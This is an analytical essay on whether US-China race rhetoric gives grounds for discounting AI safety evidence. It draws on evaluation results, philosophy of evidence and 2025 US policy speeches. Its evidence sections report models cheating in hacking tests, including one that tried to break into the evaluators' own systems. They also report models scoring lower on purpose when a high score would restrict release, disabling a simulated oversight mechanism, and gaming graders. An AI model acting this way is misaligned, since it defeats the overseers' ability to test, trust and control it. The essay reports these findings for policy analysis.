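# Race-with-China framing as grounds for discounting AI safety evidence

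## The rivalry, the evidence and the bodies that produce it

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

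The reply is an example of race framing, which presents AI development as a contest between nations, usually the United States and China, that one side will win. Since 2025 American officials have often used it to answer danger evidence, meaning the test results, incidents, research findings and expert judgements that bear on how likely or how bad harm from AI is. Is the race a good reason to give such evidence less weight? And does treating AI as a matter of national security make governments resistant to evidence of its dangers? Scholars speak of securitization when an audience accepts an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. The answer to the first question does not settle the second, because a bad argument may do little damage if officials act on the evidence anyway, while officials may use even a good argument as an excuse not to examine the evidence.

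### Frontier models, misuse and loss of control

Most of the evidence in dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose co-leads work in Beijing and Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold for size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. Evidence of danger therefore goes out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, reports that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Its evidence stops in December 2025, so anyone who quotes its capability figures, whether to argue for or against danger, is describing models that newer ones have since replaced.

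Two kinds of harm matter most in the argument about China. The first is misuse, which is deliberate harm done with a model's help, such as fraud, blackmail, hacking or, in the most extreme case, making a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices towards such a weapon.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it. The system must be capable enough to undermine control, which would take some mix of long-term planning, evading oversight and surviving attempts to shut it down. It must also tend to use those abilities against people's intentions. Finally, someone must have deployed it where it has the access and permissions to do damage.

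Newcomers tend to find the propensity strange, since nobody sets out to build it. It can come from a badly chosen training goal. Researchers found that human feedback on answers made a system better at convincing its graders that it was right, without making it right more often. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. These are toy failures, but they are hard to notice in training, because until the coin moves, an agent that has learned to seek the coin behaves exactly like one that has learned to go to that place.

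Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in them. Unlike misuse, a loss of control does not require an enemy. This difference is important for the race argument because the winner could lose control of its own model.

### What counts as evidence of danger

The clearest evidence comes from capability tests, in which evaluators give a model a dangerous task in a safe setting and see whether it succeeds. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a recent test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026 the institute reported the first model to get through a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy, its hardest network so far, has stronger security controls and no deliberately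 planted way in. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, solved it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

That is strong evidence about ability but rather weak evidence about what will happen to real companies. The institute had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk outside testing. Models often do better on tests than in practice, but in some experiments they have scored lower than they could when told that a high score would restrict their release, and they increasingly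 recognise when they are being tested. It is therefore fair to object that a result came only from a test, but the objection does not show whether the result is too high or too low.

Observed misbehaviour is evidence about what models tend to do, rather than what they can do. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on a review of the institute's own earlier hacking tests for rule-breaking. Each test had a defined scope and a set of prohibited actions, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. In one run a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it wrote and ran code on an outside service, on the open internet, to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but the attempt could have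 worked against systems with weaker security.

The AI Security Institute uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying deceptive intent, and thinks that some models may have misunderstood the rules. The tasks also called for hacking to begin with. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training details matter more than raw ability. Still, the result is better evidence than many earlier laboratory demonstrations, such as one in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers had told them to reach a goal "at all costs". That instruction explains much of the models' behaviour, whereas the instructions in the Institute's tasks discouraged cheating. Asking the models about their attempts afterwards was of little help, since they described them as wrong less than half the time.

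The objection about tests does not apply to real incidents. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The World Internet Conference finds that misuse, damage to the information environment and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable harm. On catastrophic risks, including loss of control, it says only that the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood.

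The incident record is incomplete even for everyday harms. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as one that causes a consequence such as injury, disruption or loss, so the alert at the British institute, a near miss, would not qualify. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries whose readiness the conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A record of past incidents also cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened yet. A clean record is much less reassuring for models that are a few months old than for a technology that has stayed the same for decades.

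The remaining evidence is expert judgement, including Amodei's recent appeal. People who run frontier companies have seen results that outsiders have not, but they also sell the product, so a listener can take their warnings as an admission or as a sales pitch. Surveys avoid that problem, but their results can go out of date. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that estimates have shortened a good deal since. Experts also disagree about loss of control. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about future models and how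 people will deploy them. Expert opinion can therefore establish that a danger deserves attention, but not how often it occurs, because there are no past cases to count.

Some people in China share the worry. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries, including a warning from scientists at Peking University that a runaway improvement in AI would by default end in catastrophe. It also includes a Chinese technical standard under which companies should treat with caution any model able to deceive people or copy itself. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that influential people in China hold such views but is weak evidence of how common they are.

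This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Rules that come too early may be useless or harmful, but if officials choose to wait for conclusive evidence, the harm the rules were meant to prevent may happen first.

### Developers, evaluators and governments

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. Developers know what went into the training data, what went wrong during development and how the model performed on internal tests, but they publish only some of this information. The leading developers also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A company that reports a danger may delay its own release and lose customers to a less careful competitor, so the companies that know most about the dangers have a reason not to report them. Even so, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing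 risks as their models improve, though most such commitments are voluntary.

Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, exist partly to check developers' claims. Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so evaluators cannot rebuild one to study it and depend on the access that developers give them. Cheating by models has also made evaluation harder. The AI Security Institute notes that cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol significantly affected METR's evaluation of it. Checking for such behaviour takes time that a fast release schedule may not allow.

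Governments came to this work late. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes two years of official testing that covered cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); both bodies had "Safety" in their names until 2025. They sometimes work together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model and includes a benchmark of how well models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Such a test measures both how dangerous a model is and how far the rival has advanced, so a government with no interest in the danger might still want to pay for it.

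The idea that states should build this evidence together goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The United States, China and 27 other governments signed a declaration that listed "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" as sources of substantial risk from frontier AI, as quoted by Wasil and Durgin. The summit also commissioned the international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a smaller group that included the United States and Britain, but not China, agreed to set up a network of safety institutes. The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was named the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers for their 2026 report.

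### Talk of a race before 2025

Race framing is older than any of these institutions. *Mainframes*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most of them used it only to describe the state of the world. The Americans who used it to argue for a change of course came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments used it this way most often. The count includes rivalry between companies, so it overstates talk of a race between nations, but it does suggest that the language was in use before there was much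 Chinese competition to describe.

In July 2017 China released a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and Trump said almost the same thing nine years later.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about race rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They considered the race and the rhetoric separately, and thought the dangers included cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's stated ambitions. *Mainframes* repeats the warning that great powers could neglect investment in safety if they believe they are in an arms race. Neither work gives an example of this happening. In 2018, there was little evidence about the dangers of frontier AI for a government to neglect.

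By late 2024, the race had a definite goal and the language about it had hardened. In November, a year after the Bletchley summit, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the crash effort that built the first atomic bombs. The program would be dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the words quoted by Rendall and colleagues. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the ablest people. Leadership in a broad technology is a matter of degree, and a country can do quite well in second place, but AGI gave the two countries a specific thing to reach first. Rendall and colleagues think that racing to build it would be a serious mistake, in part because both countries could lose control of what they built. They also do not think China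 has so far been bent on racing to build machines far more capable than people.

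## Discounting evidence and outweighing it

Suppose testers report that a new American model can break into a company's network without human help, and they recommend that the government delay the release for three months. An official replies that China would use the three months to catch up. She could mean at least five things, and a fact that refutes one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Five replies about China and one about the evidence

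She may mean that the finding is false: "It can't be that dangerous, because then we would have to stop and China would win." A second team getting the same result on the test would refute this denial of the danger, as would a real break-in. Denial is the extreme case of discounting, which means giving evidence of danger less credence than its quality warrants, for a reason that does not bear on its truth. She is still discounting if, for the same reason, she thinks the result is only "probably exaggerated".

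An official who outweighs the evidence accepts that the model is as dangerous as researchers say, but thinks falling behind China would be worse. More tests confirming the finding will not change her position, since she already believes it. A critic has to show that her comparison is wrong, perhaps because the United States would keep its lead despite a three-month delay, or because the lead matters less than she thinks. Outweighing is an ordinary policy argument and is sometimes correct.

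According to the futility argument, holding a model back is pointless because a Chinese company will soon release one just like it. This argument does not depend on who wins the race. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who reasoned this way about slowing AI research and compared the contest to the Cold War. The argument fails if the rival cannot build the same thing soon, if the rival would slow down too, or if the delay does some good regardless, for example by giving companies time to repair their networks. An agreement that bound both countries would remove its main premise. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative American men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

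An official can also discredit the source by saying of the testers, "These people want to hobble American companies, and Beijing must be delighted with them." A critic could show that the testers have no such motive, but having someone else repeat the test is usually quicker.

Competition with China can also be used to narrow what gets studied, before there is any evidence to discount. For example, a testing centre might decide to study hacking but not loss of control, so that the country can keep up. This decision is hard to refute because it makes no claim about the danger of losing control. A critic can only argue that the danger is plausible enough, and the research cheap enough, to justify looking. It would be a worse mistake to cite the lack of findings later as reassurance, because the centre never searched for any. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, Bradley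 Dowden allows an inference from missing evidence only where people have searched thoroughly and where the thing, if it existed, would have left something to find.

Some doubts about safety evidence have nothing to do with China. One objection is that nobody was defending the test network, so the result tells us little about real companies. Thesis9 made this point about the British institute's hardest hacking test. The objection may well be right, and only better evidence can answer it.

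People who want to beat China can also have independent doubts about a test, so it helps to ask how the official would judge the same test if the model were Chinese. British and American government testers have assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. She may reasonably find a Chinese model more threatening because of who controls it. But if she accepts a high score as proof of what the Chinese model can do and dismisses the same score from an American one, she is objecting to something other than the test.

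### What a rival changes

Rivalry with China changes what is at stake in a decision about an AI system, but does not by itself change how likely the system is to be dangerous. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can do so whether or not a Chinese company has a similar model. Rivalry can increase the danger indirectly if developers skip tests because they are in a hurry, which gives officials more reason to worry.

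Dowden defines an appeal to consequence as arguing that a belief is false because it implies something one would rather not believe. Wishful thinking is a similar mistake, in which someone treats the hope that something is true as evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a threat to evict you. If the threat is meant to make you join a demonstration against the expansion of a park, it gives you a reason to join, but if it is meant to make you believe that a certain candidate is the best one, it gives you no reason to think that is true. Similarly, the threat from China may be a reason to hurry, but it cannot be a reason to think the model is safe. Discrediting the source is often an example of the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

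Experiments provide evidence that people make this kind of mistake. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people doubt a problem more when they dislike the proposed remedy. In one experiment, described in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then evaluated a policy to address the warming. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not change with the policy, but in another experiment supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The samples were small, between 120 and 188 people.

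Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025) ran four more experiments in *Solution spillover*, using issues that did not divide Americans by party until the researchers attached a liberal or conservative solution to them. People then played down a problem when its solution clashed with their politics and exaggerated it when the solution suited them. Someone who already wants to regulate AI companies is, in turn, tempted to overrate the danger. All this research is about domestic politics, so it suggests that officials could plausibly discount AI safety evidence because of the race with China, but it does not show that any official has done so.

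### A worked example

The difference between discounting and outweighing is easier to see with numbers. Leaving aside its other costs and benefits, a delay is worthwhile if

Delaying AI development for safety is worthwhile if the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from catastrophe, is greater than the rise in the chance that the rival is first, multiplied by the loss from the rival being first.

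In an invented example, the official counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 units and coming second to China as a loss of 30. The delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raise the chance of China coming first by 5 points.

| | Benefit of delay | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2 points × 100 = 2.0 | 5 points × 30 = 1.5 | Delay |
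| The official thinks that losing to China is twice as bad | 2 points × 100 = 2.0 | 5 points × 60 = 3.0 | Proceed |
| The official marks the danger down because its implication is unwelcome | 0.5 points × 100 = 0.5 | 5 points × 30 = 1.5 | Proceed |

The second row shows outweighing and the third shows discounting. Both end in the same decision, so a reader can't tell from the decision alone which one produced it. In the second row, the official needs to justify using 60 instead of 30, and she may be able to. In the third row, she has learned nothing new about the model. If the true figure is still 2 points, her choice leaves her 0.5 worse off by her own values.

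The futility argument can justify going from 2 points to 0.5. If a Chinese company would soon release an equally dangerous model, holding back the American one prevents less harm. This lowers the estimated benefit of the delay without changing the estimate of how dangerous the model is.

With losses of 100 and 30, the official should be indifferent when the fall in probability is exactly 1.5 points. Evidence is especially valuable near that threshold. Suppose she thinks the true fall is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5 points. The average is 1.5, so she has no reason to prefer either delaying or proceeding. A test that revealed the true fall would let her proceed if it was 0.5 points and delay if it was 2.5, when delay is better by 1.0. The test is therefore worth 0.5 on average. If the two possibilities were 1 and 3 points, she would already lean towards delay, and the same test would be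 worth only 0.25.

This is an example of a result that Mehrez and Stulman published in 1982. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* explains that if the range of possibilities moves up or down without changing shape, perfect information is worth most where the decision-maker is indifferent between the options. Its value also grows with the loss from a mistake, as the blog Healthcare Economist notes about drug trials. If both losses in the example double, so does the value of the test. An official who considers the contest too important to wait for better evidence may therefore be wrong, because the contest's importance can be a reason to wait. She still has to subtract from the test's value what it costs and any time lost to the rival.

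She may have a point when the danger is far from the threshold. If losing to China counts as a loss of 60, delay is worthwhile only when the fall exceeds 3 points. A test that could return only 0.5 or 2.5 would not change her decision. So it can be rational to skip a test because of China, but only for someone already confident that the danger is below the threshold. Even then, the test might show engineers what to repair.

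### Can the stakes raise the standard of proof?

An argument from the philosophy of science seems to support the official in the third row. Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people can die from taking a drug wrongly declared safe or from going without one wrongly declared unsafe. The official could say that she wants more proof than usual because a false alarm about AI would give China the lead.

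The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* includes several replies to Rudner. In 1956, Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. The rule for delay works this way, since it requires a probability but no verdict on whether the model "is dangerous". The loss from coming second is already on the other side of the comparison. If the official lowers her estimate of the danger because of China and then also weighs the loss to China, she counts the same concern twice.

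Heather Douglas, who broadly agrees with Rudner, thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence or justify dismissing it. Her critics object that this limit is hard to enforce, since a scientist who dreads a conclusion can choose a statistical model that is unlikely to reach it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject the distinction altogether and argue that letting social values influence scientific standards of proof leads to wishful thinking. The dispute is still open, but it does not help the discounter much. Douglas would let the official openly demand stronger proof before acting, but not report a lower probability.

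### A dangerous technology in the rival's hands

The example so far treats the catastrophe and the rival's victory as separate losses, but they overlap, because a model that is dangerous in American hands is also dangerous in Chinese ones. Suppose a Chinese company that came first would be more careless, adding 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. The loss from coming second would then rise by 10, to 40. The expected loss from delay would rise to 2.0, equal to the benefit, and if the Chinese company were any more careless, the official should proceed.

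This is a serious argument for racing, but it depends on the evidence that the technology is dangerous. An official who fears what a careless rival would do with the technology cannot consistently dismiss the tests that show the danger.

The overlap can also strengthen the case for delay. Chinese leaders would suffer from the same catastrophe, so convincing evidence of the danger might persuade them to slow down too. If delay then raised China's chance of being first by 2 percentage points instead of 5, the expected loss from delay would fall from 1.5 to 0.6, using the original loss of 30. That 30 also looks too high, because a country gains little by being first to build something it cannot control. Which effect is larger depends on how careful each country would be and how it would respond to the other's restraint, which no test of an American model can determine.

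### Sources with a motive

The claim that rivalry doesn't change the odds that a model is dangerous is hardest to defend when the rival has tampered with the evidence. Suppose one American model in ten has a certain dangerous flaw, and honest testers raise the alarm over 80% of the models that have it and 10% of those that don't. An alarm then raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 47%. If Chinese agents spread enough false alarms to raise the false alarm rate to 40%, an alarm raises the chance only to 18%. If they raise the rate to 80%, alarms are as common for sound models as for flawed ones, so the chance stays at 10%.

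So the official is right to give less weight to any alarm that the campaign could have produced. But if an alarm is worthless, she should return to the 10% estimate she held before hearing it and go no lower, because a worthless alarm is not evidence that the model is safe. The campaign also gives her no reason to doubt a test that her own staff ran. And she should not suspect a warning merely because China would welcome it, since China might welcome a true warning as much as a false one.

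A company that asks for rules it would profit from is a more familiar problem. A large developer might call for an expensive licensing system because small competitors could not afford it. If it would have called for licences whatever its own tests had found, the official can learn nothing about the danger from the call. But this only justifies refusing to take the company's word. The Stanford entry on fallacies gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that their factories' pollution is within the law. The studies are self-serving but may still be sound. The official can ask for the data and have someone else repeat the work.

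The company's interest is a better reason to doubt the licences it proposes than the danger it describes, because the danger could be real and licences still be the wrong response. But a developer that reports a flaw in its own unreleased model risks losing sales, so its report is more believable than a general warning about the whole industry.

Anyone who applies this standard to warnings should apply it to the race argument too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration. It told the new president that America must win the "AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese domination the greatest risk of AI. Both men had money in the industry, but that does not make them wrong about China,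 just as it does not make Amodei wrong about the danger.

Audiences do not seem to apply a consistent standard. In an experiment reported in *Controversy matters*, people read opinion pieces by a scientist and rated the scientist's credibility. Advocating a controversial policy lowered the rating when the topic was flu and raised it when the topic was severe weather.

### Stated and operative reasons

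All this assumes that officials mean what they say about China. An official's stated reason may not be the operative one, meaning the reason without which the decision would have been different. For example, an official who dislikes any regulation may mention China because it is the most persuasive argument available. In that case, refuting the race argument would leave the policy unchanged.

Competition with China can also influence officials more than they admit in public. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a press report that Biden administration officials had concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but said bluntly in private that they calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. If the report is accurate, officials were acting on concern about China before it became the usual public reason.

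Showing that race framing changed a decision requires showing what would have happened without it. One approach is to look at where else people use the argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes its use against antitrust and privacy rules, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. This suggests that some speakers cite China against any proposed rule. The evidence is weak, though, because any rule could in principle slow an industry down. Stronger evidence would be an official whose position stayed the same while estimates of the American lead went from two years to two months, since the size of the lead could then hardly explain her position.

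Experiments can isolate the effect of the message, at least on the public. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older survey in which researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different short articles. One that urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China did little to change their preferences. A warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27%. The researchers asked people which policies they wanted but not how dangerous they thought AI was, so the results don't show whether people were discounting the danger or outweighing it. A better experiment would show everyone the same evidence of danger, mention China to half of them, and ask both questions. People would be discounting if the mention of China lowered their estimate of the danger, and outweighing if it changed only the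 policy they preferred.

Researchers can't run randomized experiments on actual presidential decisions, so the best evidence of the reasons behind them is what officials wrote beforehand. Suppose an early draft of an order requires safety tests, a memo then objects that the tests would help China, and the final order leaves them out. That would be good evidence that the race argument mattered, and the memo's wording might show whether its author disputed the danger or accepted it. A speech given afterwards is much weaker evidence, because by then the official is choosing reasons for an audience.

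## How US officials made the argument in 2025

Little of the reasoning behind American AI policy in 2025 has been made public, so the record is mainly speeches, orders and plans that officials wrote to persuade people.

On 23 January, three days after returning to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump named no rival country and discussed no danger. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and to suspend, revise or rescind any measure that stood in the way of dominance. Since the policy's stated aims included national security, an official could have defended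 a safety measure on that ground. At most, the order treated dominance as outweighing the danger from AI, but Trump didn't ask anyone to estimate that danger.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known version of the argument on 11 February, in a speech of about fifteen minutes at the AI Action Summit (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he said was the conference's title "a couple of years ago". This is closest to narrowing, although a speech cannot stop anyone from studying a danger. Vance added that such conferences tend to be too risk-averse and that AI called for the opposite. He mentioned no test or incident showing that the earlier caution had been excessive.

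The most quoted line came seven minutes in, when he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The line was partly about energy policy. Vance had just complained that America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids, and he went on to say that power plants and chip factories would win the future. As a reply to evidence of danger, the line is ambiguous. He may have meant that safety work is worthwhile but does not decide who wins, which would be outweighing the evidence. He was probably discounting it, though, because "hand-wringing" suggests that the worry itself is overdone, and he gave no reason for the insult.

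Vance questioned the motives of the companies that ask for regulation. He said the people who demand it most aggressively are very often those who already dominate the market, so officials should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. This argument gives officials more reason to doubt the rule than to doubt the danger. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, was in Paris that day and shared the worry about industry capture. But he replied in *Emergency blog post* that big companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks. He also thought that company staff had little to gain from raising the alarm under this administration, yet they continued to do so.

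Vance's warning about authoritarian regimes fits none of the five responses. He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to censor speech and spy on people, and said some regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence. He told his audience that buying subsidised technology from such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Vance was himself warning of a danger, the misuse of AI by hostile states. He also promised to block adversaries' paths to threatening AI capabilities. Anyone who expects such blocking to work cannot easily make the futility argument, and Vance did not make it.

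Near the end, he made his clearest argument that the risk of holding back outweighs the danger of AI. In Paris he had held a sabre that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and he described such weapons as dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones. He said that if countries held themselves back on AI because it "could be conceived of as dangerous", they would put at risk the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. The comparison works for misuse, which depends on who holds the weapon, but it leaves out loss of control, because a sabre does nothing on its own.

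Vance then conceded that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". He did not say which concerns should stay. Brundage set aside the risks that Vance had played down and guessed that Vance might accept light rules aimed at the most extreme risks. That is a generous reading of one sentence, but the sentence does show that Vance did not deny every danger. The only danger he flatly denied was that AI would replace workers, which had nothing to do with China.

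Vance never said the word "China". He spent about a minute and a half on authoritarian regimes and roughly two minutes on foreign regulation and energy policy, mostly Europe's. The only two laws he criticised by name were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. Neither was a response to evidence about frontier models. He also did not connect his two complaints by saying that safety rules would let an authoritarian country win, so listeners had to infer that claim, which is the central step of the race argument.

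### The other speakers and the declaration

European leaders also talked about a race, but a different one. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, European Commission President von der Leyen (2025) rejected the idea that Europe was too late to catch the United States and China. "The AI race is far from over," she said, and Europe could lead it by putting AI to work in industry. She noted that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, and she treated this as a reason to speed up. But she also defended the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, as a single set of safety rules replacing 27 national ones, and said safety was in the interest of business. She also promised to cut red tape.

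President Emmanuel Macron of France was similarly torn. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) quotes him as saying that Europe would simplify its rules because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". Yet he also argued that AI needed rules to move forward, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that he thought people might otherwise reject the technology as unreliable. Macron and von der Leyen saw the United States as one of the countries Europe had to catch up with. Fear of falling behind can therefore weigh against regulation even when the rival is a democratic ally, which suggests that part of the American argument is not specific to China.

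The Chinese delegation did not present AI as a race, according to its own government. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who spoke at a side event, complained more bluntly in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025) that some countries were trying to shut down platforms for collaboration. These statements are weak evidence of how China would behave if it were ahead, because a country that is behind has much to gain from sharing.

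The text of the summit's declaration hardly supports reading the US refusal to sign it as a rejection of safety, though the refusal looked like one because China signed. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. In a short paragraph, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments companies made there. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". They did not mention loss of control or biological weapons.

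The American government gave no official reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, writes in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Americans reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections is about competition with China. The British government said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", and the prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington. Some people who worried about AI's dangers were also critical. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague, and Amodei called the summit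 a "missed opportunity".

### What supporters and critics heard

Supporters supplied the step Vance had left out. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that if cautious regulation hobbled American technology companies, autocratic governments would fill the void. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* links this to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a capable free model the month before; the share price of Nvidia, the American chip designer, fell 17%. This is a real argument about consequences, and the speed of DeepSeek's progress is relevant to it. R Street says much less about the dangers. It describes Biden's policy as "fundamentally fear-based" and blames "anti-innovation interest groups" for the tone of earlier summits, but it does not discuss any finding that might have caused the fear.

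Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, thought Vance's speech was aimed at the European Union, the big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party. Hodges, who works on technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation, admired Vance for criticizing Beijing without naming it. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, was more interested in domestic law. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber within three weeks of the speech, welcomed the move beyond safety debates. Richards also warned that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering European-style AI rules, and that the United States could fall behind its competitors if this continued.

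Critics feared another kind of race, in which each country weakens its rules because the others are weakening theirs. Computer Weekly reported that some saw the speeches in Paris as preparation for such a "race to the bottom". Jeni Tennison of the nonprofit Connected by Data was not surprised that the US refused to sign, and wondered whether Britain had a real objection or simply wanted to please Trump and American investors. According to CSIS, many civil society groups were extremely disappointed that leaders talked about accelerating when frontier models had become far more capable since the Bletchley summit. That criticism bears more directly on the evidence, because the speeches ignored this growth in capability.

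### The hearing, the companies and the moratorium

The White House asked the public for ideas for its AI action plan, and companies sent theirs in March. OpenAI warned that China could win the AI race if American developers lost the right to train on copyrighted works, and it asked for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic also wanted the United States to stay ahead, but it used that goal to argue for tighter controls on chip exports and for a government able to test both American and foreign models for national security dangers. Such testing would produce more evidence about those dangers.

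On 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its witnesses came from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the cloud computing company CoreWeave, all with money at stake. Senator Ted Cruz, the chair, argued that the US should beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style regulation would get in the way. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for the American lead. Two years earlier he had suggested to another Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but the increase in models' capabilities since then is not an obvious one. The witnesses talked mostly about chips, electricity and exports, so the hearing did little to establish whether the danger had grown or shrunk.

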